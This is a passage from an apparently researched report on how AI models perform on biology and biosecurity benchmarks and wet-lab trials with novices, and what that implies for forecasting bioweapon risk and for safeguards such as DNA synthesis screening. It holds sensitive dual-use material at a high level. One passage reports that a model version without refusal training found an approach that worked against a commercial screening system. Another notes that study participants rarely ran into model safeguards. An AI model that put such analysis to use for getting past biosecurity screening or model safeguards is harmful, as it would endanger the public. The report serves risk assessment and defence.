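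The biologists averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on the screening task and 20% on programming the robot. All eight models beat the median biologist on every task they attempted, but three refused the screening task every time. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores on programming the robot. The scores leave out attempts that models refused.

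Much of the models' lead came from programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outpaced the experts most consistently in coding. It suggests that the screening task may be the better guide to risk, because it depends more on biological creativity. That task has no published method, and models did worst on it. The results therefore fit the idea that software skill transfers to biology, but mainly to the parts that involve programming.

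A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusal training later set a record on SecureBio's screening task. It reliably found a known approach that worked against one commercial system, though SecureBio judged that the approach would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. The release version refused the task.

*BixBench3* (2026) is much closer to a full research project. It has 20 tasks, each from a published study. The model gets the raw data, the research question and the methods, and must reproduce a median of five results per task, such as a table of which genes are more active in one group of cells. A program compares the output with the published results, and biologists helped set how closely they must match to preserve the scientific meaning.

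GPT-5.6 Sol did best of 13 models, reproducing 48% of the results. If success on each result were independent, a model with that score would reproduce all five results of a typical study about 3% of the time (0.48⁵). The results build on each other, so the real figure is probably higher, but it must be well below 48%.

The failures looked more like problems with software work than with biology. The lowest-scoring attempts were about twice as likely as the average attempt to end too early or to keep repeating a failed step. Models averaged 37% on studies with under 50 gigabytes of data and 10% on those with over 100. Claude Opus 5 lost points on three tasks by saving some results in the wrong format. Progress in software skills should help with all of these problems, so scores on this kind of work could rise quickly.

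Longer chains of analysis weren't consistently harder. Averaged across models, the success rate was 30% for results that come straight from the raw data, 44% for those that needed one further analysis, and 24% for those that needed more.

*BixBench3* also leaves out much of what makes research hard. A program can mark the results only if every model uses the same methods, so the instructions specify which methods to use. A model that chose a different but valid method could fail, and models don't have to decide which question or analysis is worth pursuing.

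The open-weight model GLM 5.2 scored 46%, two points below the leader, although AISI found it to be four to seven months behind on cyber. A two-point difference means little with only 20 tasks, so open-weight models may have almost no lag on this kind of biology.

SecureBio has also tested broader work. In a task that is mostly machine learning, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt published biological AI tools from their scientific papers and recovered 82% of the original performance on average. On a protein-design workflow that uses biological design tools, it did best on every step it attempted but refused the highest-level planning. GPT-5.5 had refused so much of the workflow that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest.

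Three SecureBio experts also spent about 22 hours talking directly with GPT-5.5. In one case it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. SecureBio's experts also talked with GPT-5.6 Sol and said it helped meaningfully with technical work, but they thought people still had to supply judgement and perspective. These are impressions from a few people without a comparison group, but they cover choosing what to do, which the scored tasks mostly leave out.

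### What novices gain from the models

A model's score doesn't show how much it helps a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds and some Python experience, typically did one long design or coding task in a single condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were from 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

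The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models still failed more than four times out of five. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, because the paper calls the interval an odds-ratio interval and the percentages fit that reading better. Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, while multiplying the accuracy itself gives 21%. The ratio of accuracies is probably closer to 3.5.

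On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but scored 25% to the experts' 33% on the fourth, a test of molecular biology methods. The gains are large, but the written-test results depend on only ten people.

Models made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Both groups had the key scientific paper, so models may help novices mainly by finding the right information. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

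Models often did better alone than with a novice. Models alone scored 49% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25% for novices using them, and 61% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42%. Novices using models clearly outscored the models alone on only one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard questions. But some participants had found its full questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

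Part of the problem is that novices can't easily tell good answers from bad ones. Most tried to check what the models told them, but when participants using models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer that loses one point on a test could waste weeks in a laboratory. Hindustan Times reports that models gave novices no significant advantage in the first randomised wet-lab trial.

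A forecaster who extends the trend in models' own scores may therefore predict that novices using those models will reach a given level earlier than they do. The gap between models' scores and novices' scores could shrink as models get better at checking their own work, or if people learn to defer to them, since novices who deferred more did better. It could also grow if models improve faster than people learn to use them.

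Almost 90% of the study's participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This shows that the safeguards rarely got in the way of the study's test questions, but the finding may not hold for someone planning an attack, who would have to ask for other things.

### Whether the software trend predicts these scores

No published study appears to have tested whether models with longer software horizons score higher on these biology tests. They probably do, because general capability correlates strongly with WMDP scores, but it is an open question whether any relationship would remain after controlling for release date.

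It would be hard to tell from the public VCT scores whether a model's software horizon helps predict its VCT score once its release date is known. Among nine models that TakeOverBench lists from December 2024 to November 2025, release date alone has a correlation of 0.73 with the VCT score. A straight line fitted to the nine scores rises by about 15 points a year, and a typical model is four to five points off the line, which is about four months of progress. To improve on release date, the software horizon would have to explain some of that difference. With nine models, the correlation between software horizon and VCT score, after adjusting both for date, would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.37 would be enough.

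Individual models give mixed evidence on whether software skill predicts virology skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at fixing software bugs than its general capability predicted, but it scored 40% on the VCT, below o3, which was five months older. o3 scored 16 points higher on the VCT than GPT-4.5, which came out less than two months before it. OpenAI had trained o3, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length. That kind of training also helps with programming, so software and virology scores probably rise together partly because the same training improves both, and not only because newer models are better in general. Refusals and test settings could account for some of these differences.

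It's also unclear whether the two fields improve at the same rate. METR's estimate of the software horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 2.4 doublings. Between the same two models, the VCT score rose from 31% to 48%, an increase of 0.72 in log-odds. If the slope (β) for virology questions were 0.6, as in software, that increase would equal 1.2 doublings, and virology would be improving at half the speed of software. If the slope were 0.3, it would equal 2.4 doublings, and the speeds would be the same. Nobody has measured this slope, and the VCT alone isn't enough to estimate it, because experts had roughly the same time for every question.

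Agentic biology tests don't rank models consistently either. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on *BixBench3*, by 48% to 41%. The order was reversed on a test by the company LatchBio of analysing pathogen genetic data for public-health monitoring. xAI reports in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) that its own model, Grok 4.6, averaged 53.5% on the LatchBio test, behind Claude Opus 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's formatting errors explain part of the reversal. Still, a software score that ranks either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 above the other can match their order on only one of the two tests.

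The software trend is therefore good evidence that computational biology scores will keep rising, but it does not provide a tested estimate of how fast. It is also little help in predicting which of several leading models will be best at a particular biological task.

### What a biological time horizon would need

A time horizon for computational biology would let forecasters compare the field directly with software. METR's method would work in principle, but its tasks include no biology, judging by the list in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). For biology tests, the only data on human completion times are usually time limits.

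Time limits are especially misleading when most experts fail. VCT questions took experts at most 15 to 30 minutes, but only 22% of their answers were right. Dividing the limits by the success rate, as METR did for computer use, gives about one to two and a quarter hours. The adjusted times are more than two doublings longer, which is about nine months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The adjustment may not make sense here, because an expert who lacks a piece of knowledge won't necessarily find it by trying again.

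*ABC-Bench* has a similar problem. Its experts spent 175 hours in total, or about five hours per submission. The limit was five hours, so most of them apparently ran out of time. Their low scores suggest that few attempts succeeded, which would leave little data for calculating how long each task takes.

Model run times can't substitute for the missing human times. Models averaged 6.8 hours per task on *BixBench3*, but there is no human time to compare this with. *BIABench* (2026), a test of analysing biological images, found no relationship between run length and score across repeated runs of the same task. Across all tasks, runs that scored below 10% took a median of 21 minutes, twice as long as those that scored at least 50%, so a long run can mean that the model is stuck.

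Together, existing tests could cover much of the necessary range of task lengths. VCT questions take minutes, *ABC-Bench* tasks take hours, and GeneBench-Pro estimates 10 to 40 hours of expert work for each of its 129 genetics and medical data problems. But the short tasks are mostly questions and the long ones are mostly programming, so if a model did worse on the long tasks, nobody could tell whether length or the type of work was responsible. A better set would have the same kind of work at several lengths, such as one analysis, a chain of three, and a full study.

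The results also have to be checkable, and in biology, making them checkable tends to remove part of the difficulty. BixBench3 specifies the methods so that a program can mark the results, but a scientist might spend days choosing those methods. GeneBench-Pro leaves that choice to the model by using simulated data with a known answer, but the simulated data may be tidier than real data. Expert graders could judge open-ended work, but they are slow and disagree with each other. Marking some tasks both ways would show how much the automatic marks overstate performance, as METR found they did when it judged software more strictly.

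Researchers would need a separate rule for scoring refusals. If they count refusals as failures, a model with strict safeguards will seem to have a short horizon whatever its ability, but if they exclude them, they measure the model only on tasks that don't trigger its safeguards. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, so its high score on the rest is weak evidence of its ability. The best solution is to test versions without refusal training, which outside researchers can get only from the developers.

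Such a measurement would be affordable. Suppose researchers wanted 100 tasks that take experts up to five hours, with four attempts at each. At the $200 per finished task that *ABC-Bench* paid, the 400 attempts would cost $80,000. If only a quarter of attempts succeeded and researchers wanted four successes per task, the cost would be about $320,000. Tasks that last days would cost more, and scarce specialists would probably want higher pay. But once researchers had the human times, they could run several generations of models on the same tasks within weeks and get a first trend without waiting years for new releases.

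## From correct answers to work at the laboratory bench

OpenAI and Anthropic define their novice thresholds by what people can make, so a model's correct answers count only if they help somebody get a physical result. One large randomised trial has tested whether the best models of mid-2025 give such help, and it found no clear benefit. Researchers disagree about whether this was because the participants lacked skill at the bench or because the models gave them bad advice. The disagreement matters for forecasts because models' advice should improve along with their software capability, while people's manual skill may not.

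### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in synthetic biology, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects and another third from other scientific or technical ones, so they roughly match the people with basic technical training mentioned in the two companies' policies.

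All participants could use the internet, and a random half (77 people) could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They had up to 156 hours and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

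Three of the tasks made up the core sequence, which used harmless substitutes to simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
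| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture, keeping cells alive over several generations, came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models passed it, compared with 63% of the others. That difference is significant by itself, but the researchers didn't adjust for testing several tasks. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

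The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because everyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to last to the end.

### What so few completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. If three more people with models had succeeded, their group's success rate would have been 1.38 times that of the group without models, instead of 0.79 times.

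The trial does rule out a very large effect under its conditions. Four completions out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, far below the 40% that the researchers assumed when they planned the trial. Most of the forecasters and experts whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed beforehand also expected a higher rate than the trial found (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

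The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

The researchers fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are related and that some participants are more able than others. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true figure is above one. This is weak evidence of a modest benefit, because the analysis was not planned beforehand and relies partly on tasks outside the core sequence.

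The same analysis puts the effect on the whole core sequence at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), below the 2.9 that comes from multiplying 1.42 by itself for three tasks, probably because the same able people tend to pass several tasks. The raw results also suggest this overlap. Only people who had passed cell culture could attempt virus production. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at cloning, about 3% of the group with models and 2% of the other group would have completed all three tasks. These are about half the actual rate for the first group and a third for the second. An average over all novices may therefore be a poor guide to the few who are most likely to succeed.

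All these intervals exclude the fivefold increase that Anthropic used as its threshold for Claude Opus 4, though that threshold was for a different kind of trial.

Active Site made success easier than in a real attempt by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, keeping the tasks separate and simplifying the cloning. But participants also had only eight weeks, couldn't study outside the sessions and couldn't ask another person for help, which made success harder.

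### Wrong advice before the bench

Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of how much these wrong answers mattered. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how the team compared participants' conversations with the models to their laboratory notebooks.

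The analysis focuses on molecular cloning, in which participants had to join pieces of DNA. Before starting the lab work, they had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a method that would join them. Both choices are purely computational, so the models should have been especially useful at this stage.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials. Their notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people with a design that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) made the right product. The original study counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct, which would put the success rate at the bench at only 21%, but many of those 56 requests were for several pieces that included the right ones among others.

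Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the hands-on step "could be as high as" 41%, because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with a good design. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The figure is based on only 29 people, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 26% to 59%. If the other 31 had succeeded at the same rate with the right design, about 13 more would have finished, doubling the group's cloning success rate from 16% to 32%.

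This is a better explanation of why the models didn't help than of why novices failed. The internet-only group had to make the same choices without AI, and 18% of them completed the task. The models' mistakes therefore seem to have left people about as likely to succeed as they would have been without AI.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. This is consistent with *ABC-Bench*, where Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on a related task, designing DNA fragments. Newer models would probably remove much of this obstacle. But better advice doesn't guarantee better results, because a novice still has to ask for it, believe it and carry it out. Judging by the 41%, more than half of those who tried would probably still have failed at the bench or run out of time, even if every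 design had been right.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who see bench skill as the lasting barrier argue that it passes from person to person. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentoring, and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory that no text contains. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected an oral history of the US and Soviet weapons programmes, argues in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that if access to equipment and materials were the main barrier, biological weapons would be easy to make, because both have peaceful uses and are sold commercially. She thinks people who see access as the main barrier are wrongly applying ideas from nuclear weapons.

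Others think the barrier is weaker or is shrinking. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information technology has already eroded parts of tacit knowledge. The Active Site trial offers some support, because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, both of which are hard to explain in writing. More than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture, which requires sterile technique and judging cells by eye, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

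Part of the disagreement comes from using one term for both manual technique and judgement. Manual technique includes handling liquids precisely and keeping samples sterile. Judgement includes noticing that an experiment has failed, working out why and deciding what to do next. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) emphasises these small decisions, which never appear in the methods sections of scientific papers. A chatbot can't do the manual work, but it could supply judgement, and models' results on the troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that they already have some.

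AI agents seem to be weaker when they have to decide what to do without a well-framed question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a company preprint unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, tested agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work. Each agent saw what the laboratory had known at the time and had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria, with intervals from the low thirties to the high forties. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

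One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could give such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. The result is limited because each agent attempted each task only once. The criteria also reflect one laboratory's decisions, so an equally good alternative could lose marks.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI argues that tests built from the polished figures in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday work. Progress on tasks like OpenAI's would be early evidence that models are acquiring judgement, but it wouldn't show whether a novice can give a model the right images and observations.

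### What would settle it

A repeat of the trial with 2026 models should produce many more completions if bad advice was the main problem in 2025. If the main problem was that participants lacked bench skill, they should get further in planning but still fail at the same physical steps.

A repeat with only two groups might not separate these explanations, because a newer model could also be better at teaching technique. A third group could get written instructions that experts had checked, but no AI. If this group rarely succeeded either, correct advice would not be enough. A fourth group could get the same instructions plus demonstrations from an experienced person, which would show how much a mentor adds.

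An earlier pilot also suggests that AI can help novices with laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. They tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

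With such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about a quarter of the time. After second attempts, four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three but describes only two successes, so the final gap is unclear. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what ChatGPT contributed.

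The observations are more informative than the counts. In preliminary work, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid such errors, but its long answers slowed people down. Both are problems with the advice, but a written test would miss the first because it appears only when somebody stands in front of a particular machine.

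Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. In the Active Site trial, a participant who chose the wrong DNA had no way to show whether they could do the assembly. If the researchers had then given everyone a correct design, they could have measured bench skill in all 60 participants instead of 29, without overrepresenting the more careful ones.

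Trials also need more completions. With a starting completion rate of 6.6%, a standard test needs about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting an increase of 15 percentage points would take only about 83 per group, slightly more than Active Site had. A trial of that size can detect a large improvement in novices' ability, but it will usually miss a moderate change.

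### A model alone and a person using it

Even a model that gives excellent advice may be of limited use to someone who can't ask the right questions or judge the answers. The online study of novices had already pointed to this problem.

Medicine offers a close parallel. A trial of 1,298 people in Britain, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, gave each participant a description of a medical problem and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. Working alone, the AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Participants often left out important details and didn't always choose the right suggestion from the model.

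In laboratory work, an experiment eventually shows whether the advice was right. Participants in the Active Site trial could try again after a failure, while the people in the medical trial had no such feedback. But a failed experiment doesn't show which of many steps went wrong, and a novice who can't tell may repeat the mistake for weeks.

Using the models more didn't seem to help. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, heavier users did no better than lighter ones. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could have helped a model spot a problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think they were less useful, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

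When a model becomes more accurate, the success rate of novices using it may rise by fewer percentage points than the model's accuracy. Suppose a novice describes the problem well enough 70% of the time, the model then gives the right answer 60% of the time, the novice recognises and follows it 70% of the time, and the bench work succeeds 40% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 12%. If the model improves to giving the right answer 90% of the time, the overall rate rises only to 18%. If it also gets better at understanding vague descriptions, so that 90% of novices' descriptions are good enough, the overall rate reaches 23%.

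The second kind of improvement may already be happening, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models cope better with poor questions. A forecast based on how often models are right would miss this, as well as any improvement in users' skill. The trial's participants had received only four hours of training in using AI. One of the trial's organisers writes for METR that the result depends on both what the models can do and how well people can use them, and that many people may be slow to learn. He adds that it can take other companies months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial could therefore understate what the same models would eventually allow people to do.

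### Robotic laboratories

Robots could let a model run experiments without relying on a novice's manual skill. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, announced that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 experiments for Ginkgo's robots to find a cheaper way to produce a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 received the results of each round before planning the next, and the cost of producing the protein fell by 40%.

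Running this many experiments partly solves the problem of noisy feedback. At about 380 attempts per approach, as in the earlier example, 36,000 experiments are enough to compare about 47 pairs, while a person working by hand could compare very few.

The project suited robots unusually well. The reactions were small and quick, thousands of them used the same basic procedure, and a machine could measure the result. People still chose the goal, handled the materials and improved the procedures. Work that depends on keeping cells healthy for weeks, or on noticing something nobody planned to measure, would be harder to automate this way.

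In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that each biomedical test gives only part of the answer. She proposes that AI keep comparing hypotheses with the results as they accumulate, while scientists still choose which experiments to run.

Access to robots is growing faster than their everyday use. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes Ginkgo's Cloud Lab, which opened in March 2026 and lets scientists enter an experiment in ordinary language and immediately get a price for having robots carry it out. In a survey of 300 industry leaders that spring, only 13% saw AI delivering value in automating experiments and other scientific work, and only 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab. These results suggest that most laboratories still rely on people, but they are a poor guide to what the technology can do because the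 survey measured opinions about commercial value.

Robotic laboratories matter to forecasters mainly because part of OpenAI's Critical level involves a model running the equipment itself. They could also suddenly weaken the novice barrier, because their customers need no manual skill. Those customers would still depend on the company that owns the robots, which sees each order and can refuse it. Someone who wanted to avoid this scrutiny would have to buy, set up and maintain the machines, which also takes technical skill.

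### Why trials trail the models

By the end of 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. Active Site says it intends to repeat its own trial.

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results were published in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, with a software time horizon more than five times as long as GPT-5's. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the last part of the trial. If the advice that novices get from AI improves even roughly in step with software capability, the results were already out of date when they were published.

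According to METR, companies usually release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it. A trial like this one needs many weeks in the laboratory alone, and four leading models came out while it was running. Designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants took longer still, and the project took a team of four more than a year.

Money was a smaller obstacle than the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, which was the main constraint according to METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at about $2.9 million. The trial's cost works out to about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with two groups of 320 people would cost about $8 million, though the actual cost would probably be lower because most of the expense is fixed.

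The same account proposes running trials about twice a year and testing several models together. Companies would keep using quick benchmarks for each release, and the trials would check whether those benchmarks still predict what people can do. This plan assumes a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial turns out badly, which isn't possible once it has released an open-weight model. The account also recommends preparing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they take months to develop.

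Trials for the upper thresholds will be harder to run because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The Active Site trial is therefore only indirect evidence about Anthropic's CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level.

Even regular trials would take a long time to produce a trend. Suppose Active Site repeated its trial with groups of the same size, and five people in the internet-only group again completed the core sequence. About 20 people in the group with access to models would have to succeed, up from four, to show that the models' effect had grown since 2025. A much smaller rise would show that the new models help. Forecasters will probably learn that models help novices at the bench well before they can measure how fast that help is growing.

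## What language-model tests leave out of biological risk

Even if a trial showed that novices with AI models could do the bench work, it would not show how likely an attack is. *Highlights of Biosafety and Biosecurity Month (BBM) at the AIMST University* (Bhore, 2019) gives a common definition of biological risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Tests of a model leave out much of what determines either one. Somebody has to want to cause mass harm, obtain materials and a place to work, work for months without attracting attention, and succeed at several different tasks in a row. The harm then depends on how quickly health services notice the outbreak and what treatments they have.

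### Why the weakest stage matters most

Suppose a project has four stages, A to D, with success rates of 80%, 50%, 10% and 5%. All four must succeed, so the overall chance of success is 0.2%. The table shows what happens if better tools raise one stage's success rate by 20 percentage points and leave the others unchanged.

| Stage improved | Its success rate | Overall chance, up from 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
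| A | 80% to 100% | 0.25% |
| B | 50% to 70% | 0.28% |
| C | 10% to 30% | 0.6% |
| D | 5% to 25% | 1% |

The same improvement raises the overall chance by a quarter at stage A and fivefold at stage D. If AI models mostly help with something people could already do fairly reliably, such as finding published information, even a large rise in benchmark scores will hardly change the risk. If they help with the bottleneck, a small rise could change it a lot.

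Modest help at several stages also adds up. Improving B, C and D by half each takes the overall chance to about 0.7%, slightly more than tripling C alone. Models can help with planning and logistics as well as biology, but most evaluations test only the design and laboratory work, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. Someone who can try stage D ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Money, time and the danger of discovery limit how many attempts a person gets, and no benchmark measures those limits.

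The bottleneck also depends on the actor's skills and resources. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, while organised groups can combine that help with skills and equipment they already have. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than novices. A trained virologist may be weak at only one or two stages, so the same advice could raise the virologist's chance of success by more percentage points than a novice's. Trials with novices, like Active Site's, can't measure this difference.

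### Biological design tools

Besides chatbots and coding agents, biologists use biological design tools, which learn from protein or genome sequences instead of text. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and other tools design new proteins. Evo 2, a model of DNA, learned from about nine trillion letters of genetic code from all domains of life, though its developers left out viruses known to infect humans.

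Software scores don't measure progress in biological AI tools. A model that only reads and writes DNA can't attempt METR's tasks, and improving a model's programming doesn't give it better biological data.

In the most striking result so far, researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to humans. They started from a small, well-known phage, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. This was an advance, since earlier tools had designed single proteins or genes. But Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that the working genomes were evolutionarily close to known ones. They treat designing a dangerous organism as a separate achievement from designing a working genome, and report no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments.

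Biological design tools generally do worse the further a task is from their training data. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review based partly on expert interviews, reports that they still have difficulty predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Specialised tools beat larger, more general DNA models on some tasks. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, attributed part of the weakness to data being expensive to produce and often private, and expected progress to be irregular and harder to predict than in other areas of machine learning.

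If they are right, a smooth software trend is a poor guide to progress in these tools, even when it is accurate for software. Progress could also speed up suddenly. The experts in Teran's review expect the biggest change in two to five years, from systems that continuously design molecules, test them in an automated laboratory and retrain on the results. Such systems would produce the data that today's tools lack.

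### What changes when agents run the tools

Until recently, design tools were hard to use without training. A reporter for Transformer with a PhD in neuroscience looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little sense of the result. Coding agents can now do much of the work of using these tools. Teran reports that they can turn a researcher's general instructions into working analyses, run design tools and write new ones. GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations in April 2026, connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

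Better coding agents let more people use biological design tools, which makes the software trend relevant again, but they don't make the tools' predictions more accurate where data are missing. An agent may even hide the problem by presenting a poor prediction in confident, readable prose to someone who can't judge it. Agents' scores are therefore a better guide to how many people can use design tools than to what those tools can design.

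### What can lower the risk while capability rises

AI companies can train language models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their answers and monitor how people use them. Refusal training doesn't suit most biological design tools, because a model that works only with sequences has no way to represent what a user intends. Chan and colleagues conclude that developers of these tools have to rely on outside controls, such as removing hazardous training data, checking outputs and restricting access.

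Vetted access lets a company offer a capable model to known researchers while withholding it from everyone else. Like other safeguards, it may block scientists with harmless projects. It can also fail. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its cyber capabilities, but reports of unauthorised access appeared within days.

Screening of DNA orders happens later, between a design on a computer and a physical sample. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and fills, delays or rejects the order. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined others in calling for the United States to make screening compulsory.

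The White House took a step in that direction on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the government's standards institute has verified and report orders that raise concerns. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

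They don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law covering every supplier to the US market. Such a law could have effects abroad, including in China, which has about 34% of the world's suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

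In the four-stage example, suppose better models triple the success rate at stage C while screening cuts the rate at stage B by two-thirds. The overall chance of success stays at 0.2%. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict when models reach a capability and still misjudge whether the danger has grown.

RAND (2026) proposes nine measures that work together, because an attacker might get past any one of them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes the risk as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable". Other measures reduce the severity of an attack instead of its probability. AI can help with these too, for instance by identifying pathogens in clinical samples or planning where to monitor wastewater for new diseases.

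### Open-weight models

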